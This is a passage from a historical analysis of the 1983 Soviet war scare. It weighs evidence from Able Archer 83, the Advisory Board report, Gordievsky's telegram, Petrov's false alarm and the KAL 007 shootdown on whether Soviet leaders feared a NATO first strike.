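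The CIA's reply, in March, puzzled the Board. Its reviewers said that the estimates of 1984 and 1988 had reached "the same broad conclusions", although the first had dismissed the scare as propaganda and the second had traced it to real concern among top Soviet leaders. They also attributed the Soviet anxiety described in the 1984 estimates partly to the deaths of three Soviet leaders, but the third, Konstantin Chernenko, did not die until 1985. Fritz Ermarth, the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, was judging his own estimate when he gave his personal view in a covering note that "the failing here was not grave".

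The Board spent about a year on its review. Jones and colleagues name Anne Armstrong as its chair and Nina Stewart, its acting executive director, as the report's main author. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It interviewed no Soviet officials, so its evidence was much weaker on Soviet thinking than on what Washington had known. It recommended that the government interview Soviet officials while the Iron Curtain was opening. The Board also did not compare American military movements with Soviet ones day by day, though it thought this would be highly helpful.

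In its report of 15 February 1990, the Board said it believed that the Soviets had seen the balance of power turn against them and had thought an American first strike, "perhaps under cover of a routine training exercise", was growing more likely. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried them, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". Some Soviet forces appeared to have been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike, but American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. The Board suggested that this mixed response might reflect real uncertainty in the Kremlin and the Soviet military about what the Americans intended.

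In the report's most quoted sentence, the Board wrote that in 1983 Washington "may have inadvertently" put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Jones and colleagues, who published the report, write that it "reveals that the 1983 War Scare was real", a stronger claim than any the Board made. The Board called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence and did not want it treated as definitive.

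### A pattern, and what might have caused it

The 1984 analysts had explained the Soviet measures one at a time. The Board accepted that some of the measures had unthreatening explanations individually, but argued that as a pattern they strongly indicated a real war scare.

This is reasonable up to a point. The more odd events there are, the harder it is to believe that each had a separate explanation. But their common cause need not have been fear of an attack. In their 1989 reply to Perroots, which the State Department printed with his memorandum, the CIA's reviewers suggested that Andropov had promised the armed forces more money and better readiness in return for their help in becoming General Secretary, and that it would have helped him if the KGB exaggerated the threat. The Defense Intelligence Agency accepted that some Soviet leaders had thought a surprise attack possible, but believed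 that the measures came mainly from instability in the leadership. A struggle for power could also have produced the longer military service, the tank factories and the air-raid drills. It explains the secret orders to the 4th Air Army less well, since Andropov had been General Secretary for a year by then.

The Board also mentioned a recent report that many Soviet officials under Andropov had discussed a "desperation strike" to "level the playing field". The Board called the strike preemptive, though it would have been preventive. This report is the most alarming claim in the document, but the published text does not identify the source, and officials can discuss a strike without any leader considering one.

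The State Department's historians, who reviewed all this for their 2021 volume, were more cautious than either side. They had no doubt that the Soviet military reacted differently to Able Archer than to earlier exercises, but found the reason "unclear on the basis of the available evidence". They also thought later assessments seemed to confuse the exercise with the wider talk of war over the missiles.

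Robert Gates, who headed the CIA's analytical branch in 1983, took a view between those of Ermarth and the Board. The National Security Archive quotes him as saying that he did not think the Soviets were "crying wolf". He said they might not have believed that an attack was imminent, but they did seem to believe that the situation was very dangerous. If Gates is right, the two official judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Ermarth's team asked whether Soviet leaders expected war soon, and the Board asked whether they were afraid. But the two judgments cannot both be right about the KGB's orders, or about whether Moscow saw any possibility of an attack.

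### If the analysts were right after all

The Board called its criticism of the 1984 estimates "in larger part procedural". It thought the analysts had held to a strong conclusion by explaining away facts that did not fit, offered only one outcome, and failed to tell readers what might follow if they were wrong.

If the Soviet archives proved that nobody in the Politburo had feared an attack, the complaint that analysts explained away facts would lose most of its force, because their explanations would have been broadly correct. So would the Board's charge that Reagan had received assessments that understated the risk. But the analysts would have been right by luck, and still too confident about how Soviet leaders thought and how they had interpreted NATO's exercises, because the analysts had admitted that they knew neither.

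The charge that the estimates focused on a single outcome is partly unfair, even if the Soviet fear was real. The Board conceded that both estimates, especially the first, contained alternative explanations. But neither estimate indicated how likely each explanation was or how much it would matter if true.

The Board proposed a remedy it called comparative risk assessment. Analysts would set out each main explanation, in this case propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, or real fear. They would give each one rough odds, such as "two to one", and say how much harm the United States would risk by wrongly rejecting it. The Board accepted that in 1984 a reasonable analyst might have thought propaganda or a power struggle the most likely explanation, but it argued that wrongly dismissing a real fear would have been by far the most dangerous mistake.

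A little algebra shows what difference this makes. Let *p* be the chance that the fear is real, *L* the expected loss from ignoring a real fear, and *C* the cost of taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. Assume for simplicity that the precaution removes the danger completely and costs nothing on balance if the fear is real. It is then worth taking when *p × L* is greater than *(1 − p) × C*, or:

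*p > C / (C + L)*

In an example with invented numbers, the loss is 1,000 units. Moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday, as Perroots suggested, might do 1 unit of harm, and delaying the Pershing II might do 500. Moving the exercise is then worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1 per cent chance that the fear is real, while delaying the missiles requires more than 33 per cent. An analyst who was 90 per cent sure that the scare was propaganda should have recommended moving the exercise and opposed delaying the missiles.

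Those in Washington who suspected London of wanting to delay the missiles were thinking about the more drastic precaution. They could have rejected a delay and still taken a smaller step, such as moving an exercise by two weeks or telling Moscow about the exercise in advance.

The Board hardly discussed one weakness of the method. It thought that wrongly believing the Soviets were afraid was unlikely to make war more probable, but if pretending to be afraid wins concessions, a government has a reason to keep pretending. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, suspected that the scare was partly an attempt to split Europe from the United States. If he was right, even a small concession might have encouraged further attempts. Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can also justify almost any precaution, so it makes sense to begin with those that require little sacrifice.

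### Release and deletion

The journalist Don Oberdorfer revealed the existence of the Board's report in a 1991 book. The National Security Archive asked for the report in 2004, and an interagency appeals panel released it in October 2015, after what Jones and colleagues describe as a twelve-year fight. The censors withheld almost everything drawn from intercepted communications. At that time Britain had released only the first page of its main report on the scare.

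The State Department printed Perroots's memorandum in its official history in February 2021. The National Security Archive then asked the CIA for the original and sued when the agency refused. Judge James Boasberg read statements from security officials in private and ruled that the CIA could withhold the document because the agency "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure". The volume's editors, however, had thanked CIA staff for arranging full access to the agency's records. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024.

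The department then reissued the volume without the 15-page appendix that contained the memorandum, and did not announce the change. The Washington Post revealed the deletion in November 2025. An official told the newspaper that both courts had upheld withholding the information and that the department "was not required to provide public notice". According to the Archive, the appeals court did not address removing pages already in print, and most of the 15 pages had not been at issue in the lawsuit. The Archive lost the lawsuit, so its account is not neutral, but it republished the pages so that anyone can check them. There have been no reports since that the department has restored them.

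The Archive sees the deletion as an attempt to hide how dangerous 1983 was. The missing pages include Perroots's warning of a "potentially disastrous situation", but also the CIA's reply to him and the historians' conclusion that the reasons for the Soviet response were unclear. The deletion therefore removed evidence for the sceptics' view too. The CIA has repeatedly told the Archive that it cannot find another important document, the October 1985 report based on Gordievsky's debriefing.

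## Whether Soviet leaders expected an attack

Historians who call the war scare real and historians who call it a myth are often arguing about different things. Nate Jones and the National Security Archive mainly defend the view that Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike, and that this fear made war by mistake more likely. Simon Miles, Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and Gordon Barrass mainly deny that anyone in charge took Able Archer for the start of a real attack. The dispute involves four separate claims, and some have much better evidence than others:

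- **Soviet leaders feared that the West would soon be able to win a war with a first strike.** The evidence for this is strong.
- **Some Soviet commanders took precautions during the exercise in case it turned into an attack.** The evidence is good, though a wish to show strength could explain part of what they did.
- **The top leadership thought in November 1983 that an attack was imminent.** The evidence is weak, and a good deal of it points the other way.
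- **The top leadership considered striking first.** Almost the only support is the American advisory board's mention of a "desperation strike", from a source that the published text does not identify.

### Fear of what was coming

In January 1983 Andropov told a closed meeting of Warsaw Pact leaders that it was "difficult to distinguish" American blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step". In October his defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told the other Pact defence ministers that NATO's new missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike". Neither speech was public, so neither was aimed at Western voters, the usual target of Soviet propaganda. Soviet leaders had reasons to keep their allies alarmed, but the speeches are still better evidence of what the leadership believed than anything in *Pravda*.

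Miles does not dispute that Soviet leaders feared Western superiority. By his account, the Pact's defence ministers spoke frankly at a November meeting about how the West was pulling ahead, but never considered that NATO might strike first. This is hard to reconcile with Ustinov's words a month earlier, unless the ministers distinguished between a weapon's purpose and anyone's current plans for using it, as they may well have done.

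Fear among ordinary people is weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders expected. KGB officers in Ukraine collected questions from the audiences at their public talks, and the first international question on their list was whether a third world war was really possible. The Archive cites this as a sign of how far the fear had spread. But Soviet citizens learned about American intentions from Soviet newspapers. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) reports that Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a senior foreign policy aide in the Kremlin, later admitted that "we scared our own people".

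Andropov's opinion mattered most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Miles relies on Andropov's remark in July 1981 that the Americans wanted to declare checkmate without starting a war. In the Archive's fuller quotation, Andropov added, "Maybe I am wrong."

Both sides also cite the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington. Miles concludes from them that Soviet policymakers never envisioned an American surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. The Archive quotes Dobrynin as writing that none of the general secretaries he served believed an attack could come at any moment, with the "probable exception" of Andropov. In a very private conversation, Andropov had warned Dobrynin to expect anything from Reagan. Dobrynin dated Andropov's belief to his years at the KGB, so it does not settle what Andropov thought in November 1983. But Miles omits the exception, which matters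 because Andropov was the Soviet leader at the time.

### Precautions during the exercise

According to signals intelligence that the National Security Archive publicised in 2021, the Soviet air force armed aircraft in East Germany, and the 4th Air Army in Poland prepared to use nuclear weapons. Miles correctly replied that an unusual load on some aircraft did not prove that they carried live nuclear weapons. He also wrote that Gordievsky's story, rather than anything new about Soviet forces, later changed the mind of Leonard Perroots, the American intelligence chief. But Perroots himself gave the report on the 4th Air Army as a reason.

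Viktor Yesin gave the best Soviet testimony on the alert. In 1983 he was responsible for SS-20s in the operations department at the headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the Soviet Union's land-based nuclear missiles. He told an interviewer that his and other nuclear forces had gone on "combat alert" and that headquarters received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He was confident that Marshal Ogarkov, Chief of the General Staff, had spent the climax of the exercise in a protected command post.

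Miles also quotes Yesin's statement that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise, but leaves out the second half of the sentence. In the Archive's version, it continues, "although of course we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a strike. Yesin's colleagues believed they were watching an exercise, and they raised readiness in case they were wrong. Yesin also said that his forces never came close to launching and that he had experienced worse tension while serving in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis.

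Ustinov made a similar point in *Pravda* on 19 November, eight days after the exercise. He wrote that NATO's manoeuvres were "becoming increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". The West German parliament was to vote on the missiles three days later, so he had good reason to sound alarmed in public.

In February 1984 *Voennaya mysl'*, the General Staff's confidential journal, published a review of the same exercises by Colonel L. V. Levadov. He opened with Ustinov's warning and analysed Autumn Forge and Able Archer in detail. He wrote that the exercises had been so large and so realistic that it was "difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparation for large-scale aggression. This is the most valuable Soviet document supporting the Archive's position, because the journal was written by officers for other officers.

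But Levadov attributed the difficulty to "Western military observers". The National Security Archive suggested in 2018 that the phrase was a "fig leaf" that let a Soviet analyst criticise the Soviet military, which is possible. When the Archive quoted the passage again in 2025, it replaced the phrase with an ellipsis, which makes the sentence look like a plain Soviet admission. Levadov was writing three months after Able Archer about a whole year of manoeuvres, and he did not claim that anyone had mistaken the exercise for an attack. His article is good evidence that Soviet officers thought a large exercise could hide an attack. An officer who thought so would arm some aircraft whenever NATO held a large exercise close to the border, and more in a tense year.

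### The flash telegram

The claim that Moscow thought an attack was imminent rests mainly on one message. Oleg Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November 1983 (he could not remember which) KGB headquarters sent a flash telegram reporting an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow feared American forces "might even have begun the countdown to nuclear war".

It is unclear how much of this was in the telegram. In Miles's summary, the telegram reported an alert and Gordievsky inferred the countdown. *Able Archer* (Fraise and colleagues, 2023), a reassessment in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, follows Ben Macintyre's biography of Gordievsky in attributing the suggestion of a countdown to the KGB. Choosing between these versions would require the text of the telegram, which nobody has found. KGB officers serving in Washington at the time do not remember receiving such a message.

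The story reached the public in 1988, when the journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd wrote that the Kremlin had pressed "what came close to a panic button". His chapter had no citations and evidently came from Gordievsky, who repeated the story in two books with Christopher Andrew and in his autobiography. Miles points out that these are four versions of one man's memory, and that later historians have cited them, and one another, until they looked like a body of evidence. Gordievsky was less dramatic in Macintyre's 2018 biography, where he described the exercise as a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

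In *War Scare*, Jones pointed to British documents from the spring of 1984 that describe an "unprecedented Soviet reaction" to the exercise. Barrass, who had studied the British assessments closely, answered that they reflected Gordievsky's reports and intercepted signals. The documents therefore do not independently confirm the telegram, but they show that Gordievsky was reporting Soviet alarm within months of the exercise, while he was still working for the KGB and at risk of execution, so he did not invent it later for his readers.

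Mark Kramer, a historian whom Miles follows closely on this point, suggests that KGB informants picked up unfounded rumours about a nuclear exercise and that Gordievsky misread the resulting reports. According to Fraise, Soviet intelligence also noticed that American bases had tightened security after a bomb killed American marines in Beirut on 23 October, and that the invasion of Grenada had produced a burst of coded traffic between Washington and London. Alternatively, then, somebody at KGB headquarters could have described the tighter security as an "alert" in a real telegram whose contents were wrong.

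A telegram of this kind probably existed. It would fit the surviving message of 5 November, in which KGB headquarters asked its London officers to look for preparations. But headquarters sent such messages to find out whether an attack was being prepared, so even a worried one is poor evidence that Andropov had already concluded that it was.

### What the Warsaw Pact files can show

Miles's main contribution was to look for the answer in Eastern Europe. Czechoslovak and East German officers do not sound frightened in what they wrote about Able Archer. The section on the exercise in a Czechoslovak military intelligence report is barely more than a page long. It lists three aims: to practise consultation between governments on using nuclear weapons, to test readiness along the chain of command, and to test whether the command posts could launch the missiles. East German officers noted in their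 overview of the exercise script that the nuclear escalation did "not reflect NATO's actual assessment of the international situation".

But none of these papers dates from the days of the exercise. The Czechoslovak report belongs to a series from 1984, when everyone knew that the exercise had ended harmlessly. The East German overview and the defence minister's briefing of September 1983 both describe the script before the exercise began. The papers show that allied officers understood the plan and later considered it unremarkable, but not what anyone in Moscow thought on 8 November. Miles acknowledges that the KGB did not always trust its allies or share information with them.

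The East German spy Rainer Rupp worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels and had access to its secrets. According to Miles, he reported during the exercise that there was "no indication that NATO was preparing for war". Having such a source gave Soviet leaders good reason to stay calm. But Rupp also said he was told that "the Russians are really scared", in an interview that Barrass cites as evidence against a panic in Moscow. In a 2015 interview, he said the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that Able Archer was cover for a real nuclear strike. By his own account, his handlers contacted him on 9 November to ask whether NATO was preparing an attack.

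Barrass advises taking the 2015 remark with "a good pinch of salt". Rupp was judging Soviet leaders' thinking from Brussels, and having gone to prison for espionage, he may like to believe that he prevented a war. His two claims could still both be true. If somebody in the East was worried enough to ask him, he would have answered that nothing was happening, which might have eased the worry.

The files that survive in East Berlin are also not a fair sample. Fraise cites Vojtech Mastny, a historian who doubts that there was a near miss, as saying that Stasi officers shredded many documents as East Germany collapsed in late 1989 but kept those that showed their agents as competent or as peacemakers. Files that make the service look calm and well informed were therefore more likely to survive than files that make it look panicked.

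### The Politburo and the hospital

The Politburo, the committee of senior Communist Party leaders that governed the Soviet Union, next met on 15 November, four days after the exercise ended. Its agenda, which Miles takes from Kramer, covered only domestic business, such as choosing members of the Supreme Soviet. On 24 November the members discussed the economy and worried that the East German leadership might resent Moscow's improving relations with West Germany. They also decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft if it strayed into Soviet airspace. Judging by these discussions, the leaders do not appear to have believed that they had just escaped a nuclear war.

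Both meetings took place after the danger, if there was one, had passed. The lack of any known emergency session during the exercise is more telling. The Archive replies that Andropov was in hospital and governed from his bed, summoning ministers and generals as he needed them, so the important conversations would have left no minutes. It cites Roy Medvedev's biography, in which Ogarkov recalls that Andropov remained "fully engaged" in leading the country and its defence.

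According to Andropov's security detail, no emergency visits took place. Miles adds that most of the people Andropov would have summoned, or their close colleagues, have denied that there was a scare. But the most important people, Andropov and Ustinov, never answered the question before they died, in February and December 1984.

Miles also argues that a preemptive strike would have had to involve the Politburo, so its members would have heard of any credible sign of attack. Mikhail Gorbachev, a Politburo member close to Andropov, said that the exercise never came up there, though his main responsibility in 1983 was agriculture. But if the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was right that at most three leaders could authorise nuclear use, those three could have feared an attack without the Politburo discussing it.

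### What the witnesses remembered

The number of denials is still impressive. Georgy Kornienko, first deputy foreign minister, said twice that Able Archer had never come to his attention. Anatoly Chernyaev, later Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, said that "we can rule out that there was real fear of a nuclear attack". The deputy head of intelligence for the Northern Fleet called Able Archer "just a typical exercise". Igor Kondratyev, a military intelligence officer, snapped after a long series of questions that he did not understand the interviewer's special interest in it.

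Some Soviet officers who denied ever having worried about Able Archer may have done so honestly because they did not recognise the name. They usually called the whole autumn series of exercises Autumn Forge. Fraise suggests that codes of military bravery may also have discouraged officers from admitting fear or errors of judgment. Marshal Akhromeyev, who dismissed Gordievsky's revelations as "self-serving falsifications", was defending the General Staff, where he had been second in command. But he had a point that the General Staff would probably not have shared its secrets with a KGB officer bound for a Western embassy.

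Memories can also change without anyone meaning to deceive. In 1988 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, recalled that the president had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid, in a way "we could not let bother us", or pretending. But in his diary for 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended it. McFarlane's recollection left out Reagan's wish to reassure them. Published diaries allow a similar check on Soviet memories. Miles lists those of Chernyaev and of Vorotnikov, a Politburo member, among the Russian sources that do not mention Able Archer.

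The strongest reason to believe the denials is that the Archive's own witnesses agree with them. Vitaly Kataev, who worked on defence for the party's Central Committee, gave the most alarming account. He remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" in which the staff organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. Geli Batenin of the General Staff could not recall a tenser time since 1962, but did not fear imminent war. Andrian Danilevich, who wrote the General Staff's main reference work on strategy, vividly remembered "frightening situations" but said that there was never a sense of an immediate threat. Akhromeyev believed that the United States might one day start a war, but saw no immediate threat of one. These men were not protecting a shared story, since they were willing to describe fear, tension and long hours, and denied only that they had expected an imminent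 attack.

Danilevich thought that the KGB might have overstated the tension because its officers were "generally incompetent in military affairs". This could explain much of the conflict in the evidence. Barrass argues that Soviet military planners expected an American first strike to begin with Pershing IIs, which had not yet arrived, so activity at NATO's air bases meant little to them. A KGB officer counting lit windows might not have known that. The Archive concludes that the General Staff seems to have feared an imminent strike less than the KGB did. Barrass believes that Andropov expected no attack during the exercise, but he is inferring this from a thin record, and Andropov had led the KGB for fifteen years.

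### The Korean airliner

An unplanned event in September 1983 showed how Soviet forces responded to an apparent threat. On 1 September, a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard, after the airliner strayed from its route between New York and Seoul.

In the spring, American naval aircraft had flown a mock bombing run over Zeleny, a small island in the Kuril chain where the Soviet Union had a military site. The staff of the Joint Chiefs admitted that aircraft "probably did pass over" the islands, but the State Department rejected the Soviet protest because it did not recognise the territory as Soviet. Andropov responded with an order to shoot to kill if any aircraft crossed into Soviet territory again.

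On the night of the shooting, an American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying near the airliner's path to observe a Soviet missile test. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, Soviet ground controllers believed they were tracking a second reconnaissance aircraft, and it was "unthinkable" for them to let such an intrusion pass after the overflights that spring. Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East Germans later that month that Soviet forces would never have fired if they had known it was a passenger plane. He had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but the American history supports him.

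The shooting suggests that Soviet air defence was ready to assume that an intruder was hostile and to act on that assumption. But nobody assumed anything worse than espionage, and no evidence suggests that the controllers took the airliner for the start of an attack.

The next day the Politburo held an emergency meeting, chaired by Konstantin Chernenko because Andropov was away. Miles argues that if the leaders met in full over an airliner, they would surely have met over signs of a nuclear attack. This is fair, though the airliner was an international scandal that Moscow had to explain publicly, and a secret alert would have needed no explanation. The meeting also came too late to prevent the deaths of 269 people, which resulted from a standing order and a mistaken identification and did not depend on any leader expecting a war. Kryuchkov later called the shootdown the most dangerous episode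 of the decade, and many Russian memoirists agree.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated a mass launch of missiles from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, quickly and correctly judged the alarm false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment immediately.

Miles argues that somebody would have challenged Petrov if Soviet commanders had been living in constant fear of a surprise attack. People who expect an attack tend to find confirmation of it, and here a warning system had signaled the very attack they supposedly feared, less than four weeks after the airliner was shot down. This is perhaps the best single piece of evidence against the idea that Moscow was ready to believe in an attack at any moment. Unlike the interviews, it is a record of what officers did at the time.

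Petrov's decision to dismiss the warning is limited evidence of what Soviet leaders expected. He said in later interviews that the system had reported only five missiles, and that he expected a real American attack to involve far more. The satellites had been in service for only about a year, and he did not fully trust them. A larger false alarm from a more trusted system might have been harder to dismiss, and another officer might have reported the same warning to his superiors as genuine.

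The consequences of a mistake also differed greatly. The air defence commanders risked shooting down the wrong aircraft if they assumed the worst, and letting a spy plane escape if they did not. Petrov's superiors risked starting a nuclear war. Soviet officers could therefore be quick to fire on an intruder and still be slow to believe in a missile attack.

### Did anyone consider striking first?

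Jones has written that the Soviets "mistook a NATO war game for the prelude to an actual attack", and the journalist Marc Ambinder wrote in a 2018 book that Soviet leaders "prepared to strike first". Soviet forces did practise preemption. General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet exercise Zapad 83 rehearsed, for the first time since the Second World War, how to respond on learning that an enemy's leaders had decided on a surprise attack, and that the response was to attack first. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile expert, told an American interviewer after the Cold War that both countries' nuclear postures were based on preemption.

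These men were describing a conditional plan. Varennikov's scenario required "reliable data" on the enemy's decision, and there is no sign that anyone in Moscow believed they had such data in November 1983, when KGB headquarters was still asking its officers to look for it. Fraise finds no empirical support for the claim that the Soviet Union was about to launch a preemptive attack, and the Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an imminent launch. So Miles is attacking an opinion that is common in newspapers and popular books but that careful defenders of the war scare no longer hold. An armed squadron waiting for orders would have looked the same whether it was preparing to fire first or to fire back.

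### A weak match

In *Article Review 1024*, a largely admiring review of Miles's article, Joseph Torigian (2021) of American University calls it "facile" to take Miles's findings as a sign that nuclear war is unlikely even in bad times because leaders on both sides know what it would mean. He asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 that could have made another incident more dangerous, and how powerful a "match" Able Archer was.

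Miles shows that Able Archer was a weak provocation. The exercise happened every year, the Warsaw Pact knew roughly what it involved, and Soviet officers believed they would recognise a real nuclear release order. If it did not lead to escalation, that may be more because the provocation was weak than because the underlying risk of war was low. Torigian thinks Petrov's false alarm is arguably a better test of crisis stability, because it looked much more like an attack.

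He also notices that Miles describes the underlying tensions differently in his article and his book. In the article, Miles writes that policymakers worried the confrontation was spiralling out of control. In the book, *Engaging the Evil Empire*, Miles writes that Reagan and Andropov both wanted better relations, and that quiet contacts between their governments kept the crisis from getting worse. Both descriptions can be true, but the second makes 1983 look considerably safer.

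Torigian's objection becomes more serious if the two autumn events are taken together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a satellite alarm is 100 times more likely during a real attack than during an ordinary watch. An officer who thinks beforehand that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 should put it at about 0.1 per cent after the alarm, and would be right to call the alarm false. If he starts at 1 in 100, because his country's bombers are armed and his superiors have warned him about an exercise, he should put it at about 50 per cent after the same alarm. Petrov's alarm came on a night when nothing else was happening. Six weeks later, Soviet squadrons in East Germany stood armed and the missile forces were on alert. A second false alarm on 8 November would have reached men who had been told to watch for an attack, even if none of them had believed that morning that one was coming.

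Fraise reaches a similar position with a different argument. The reassessment finds no compelling evidence that senior Eastern bloc leaders believed in an attack, but holds that it is too soon to conclude that the exercise carried no risk of escalation. Soviet field commanders had no formal authority to launch nuclear weapons on their own, but they may have been physically able to launch some of them. An accident or a misunderstanding among the forces in Germany and Poland could have become dangerous regardless of what Andropov, who was in hospital, believed. Because this claim is about what might have happened, Politburo documents cannot refute it, but it is also hard to prove.

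Fraise asks whether the burden of proof should fall on those who see danger or those who trust the existing nuclear order, but does not answer. The Cuban missile crisis is one reason to be patient. Many analysts once believed Kennedy and Khrushchev had been in full control in October 1962, and it took decades for evidence to emerge that they had not. Similar evidence may not emerge about Able Archer. Most of the people historians could have asked are dead, and the Russian military and KGB files from November 1983 remain closed, partly because they may describe command procedures that Russia still uses.

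## How much of the danger came from the missile deployment, and what the deployment gained

In February 1980 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the East German spymaster Markus Wolf that nuclear war might be a real threat. Wolf had never seen him so gloomy. Andropov said that Washington was using every available means to gain nuclear superiority, and he cited remarks by President Carter and his adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Fischer quotes the conversation from Wolf's memoirs, which appeared 17 years later, so the wording may not be exact. But if Wolf had the date right, Andropov was worried while Ronald Reagan was still seeking his party's nomination, and almost four years before the first Pershing II reached West Germany.

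NATO had announced the missile deployment two months before that conversation, but the weapons Wolf mentions are the MX and the Trident, which the United States was building for its own strategic forces. The deployment was one of several things that frightened Soviet leaders or made their fear more dangerous.

| Cause | When it began | What it best explains |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet doctrine of preemption | Long before the 1980s | Why fear could have led to a Soviet strike |
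| NATO's missile plan | Announced December 1979, first missiles November 1983 | Fear of decapitation, and the KGB's urgency in early 1983 |
| Reagan's rhetoric | 1981 | Distrust of American offers |
| Air and naval probes | February 1981 | Doubts about Soviet warning systems, and the attack on the Korean airliner |
| Missile defence | March 1983 | Andropov's public alarm |
| Andropov's illness | Severe from September 1983 | Doubts about how well Moscow would decide in a crisis |

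A belief that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War made all of these worse. The KGB's foreign intelligence branch had reached that conclusion by early 1981, with the help of its computer model. The army was stuck in Afghanistan, Cuba was draining Soviet funds, and friendly governments in Angola and Nicaragua were fighting insurgents. Fischer thinks this decline explains more than the personalities of Reagan and Andropov do, and points out that RYaN continued after both men's time in office. That is weak evidence, since intelligence programmes often outlast the reasons for them. But if Fischer is right about the decline, NATO could not have removed the fear by keeping the Pershing II in America.

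### Bombers over the Pole

The American probes of Soviet borders began in mid-February 1981, three months before Andropov announced RYaN. Bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on. Squadrons flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute. There might be several flights in one week, then none for several weeks. The first aim was to deter Moscow from using force against Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement. Fischer's *Threat Perception, Scare Tactic, or False Alarm?*, a classified article that preceded his monograph, adds that the White House was playing on what it took to be the Soviet image of Reagan as a "cowboy".

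The navy went further. During the 1981 exercise in northern waters, the allied fleet kept radio silence, jammed radars, sent out false signals and evaded a Soviet satellite launched to find it. Carrier fighters then flew 1,600 kilometres, about twice the range that most experts thought possible, to make a mock attack on Soviet reconnaissance aircraft as they refuelled in the air. Four ships spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula. Three carrier groups took part in the Pacific exercise of April and May 1983, and American submarines operated in the protected waters where the Soviet navy kept many of its missile submarines. The chief of naval operations told Congress that the Soviets were "as naked as a jaybird" on Kamchatka and knew it.

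Soviet missile submarines were part of the force Moscow would have needed to retaliate after a first strike. By practising attacks on them, the US Navy threatened Moscow's ability to retaliate, just as the Pershing II did, and its ships were already at sea. A Soviet admiral in 1983 had seen an American fleet arrive unannounced but knew the Pershing II only from reports.

The KGB had already asked for research on early warning in 1979, so the probes cannot have given it the idea for RYaN, though they may help to explain why a research topic became an order to the whole service in May 1981. Fischer shows that RYaN followed the probes, and he reports that American officials connected the two when they first learned of the programme. But his account of the flights comes largely from a 1994 book by Peter Schweizer, who argued that a secret American offensive had brought down the Soviet Union.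 The former officials Schweizer interviewed were proud of the flights and had little reason to play down their effect.

The probes did their clearest harm in the Far East. Moscow protested the spring overflight of the Kuril Islands, claiming that American aircraft had flown 32 kilometres into Soviet airspace and stayed for up to 20 minutes. The air defence command there remained on alert all summer, and some senior officers lost their posts or were reprimanded. The next intruder was the Korean airliner. Shooting it down was the only misjudgment of the war scare known to have killed anyone, and it resulted from the overflight and the shoot-to-kill order that followed, not from the Pershing II.

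### Words, shields and a sick man

Harsh words probably did less damage by themselves. In early 1981 the Politburo cautiously hoped that Reagan's rhetoric was campaign talk and that he would become more "realistic" in office. The rhetoric became more alarming as weapons and exercises seemed to confirm it. The Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin quoted Andropov's view that Reagan was "unpredictable" to explain why Andropov had come to think an American attack possible. The border flights were designed to make Reagan seem unpredictable.

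Soviet leaders feared missile defence more as a sign of where technology was going than as a working shield. Days after Reagan's announcement, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Chief of the General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could not match American weapons "for a generation or two". He said that modern arms depended on computers, which American children played with, while his own ministry did not have one in every office. The remark is fairly credible because Ogarkov was speaking privately and contradicting his public position, though Gelb published it only in 1992.

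Andropov's illness added to the danger in a different way. It left a dying man responsible for a decision that he might have had to make in minutes, though it led nobody in Moscow to expect an American attack. In the comments that the State Department printed, the CIA's reviewers listed the wider instability in the leadership alongside American policy, the new strategic weapons and the NATO deployment, without ranking them. The Defense Intelligence Agency put the instability first.

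### What the missiles added

The deployment made a general Soviet fear more specific by giving it a date and a method of attack. In February 1983 the KGB cited the coming Pershing II deployment as one reason RYaN was urgent. The missile was still nine months away, so a weapon can evidently frighten an opponent as soon as it is announced. The start of RYaN in 1981 is weaker evidence for this, because so much else was happening that spring.

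Late in 1983 Sergei Tarasenko, an adviser in the Soviet foreign ministry, saw a top-secret KGB paper. He recalled at a conference ten years later that it reported the United States had prepared everything for a first strike and might try to disable the Soviet system with a surgical attack on its command centres. Fear of such an attack had therefore reached the top of the ministry. But Tarasenko's superior asked him for a political response, and his team proposed leaking that Moscow knew of the American plans and was not afraid of them.

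In a war, the Pershing missiles would have given both sides reason to strike early. Their bases were exposed, and a Warsaw Pact advance might have overrun them, so American commanders would have faced pressure to fire the missiles before losing them. Soviet planners could see this and had reason to destroy the missiles first. Fischer goes further and infers from the KGB's insistence on "very early" warning that Moscow meant to strike the Pershing sites as soon as RYaN detected an attack. Soviet doctrine makes this plausible, but the KGB's telegram referred to time to prepare retaliation.

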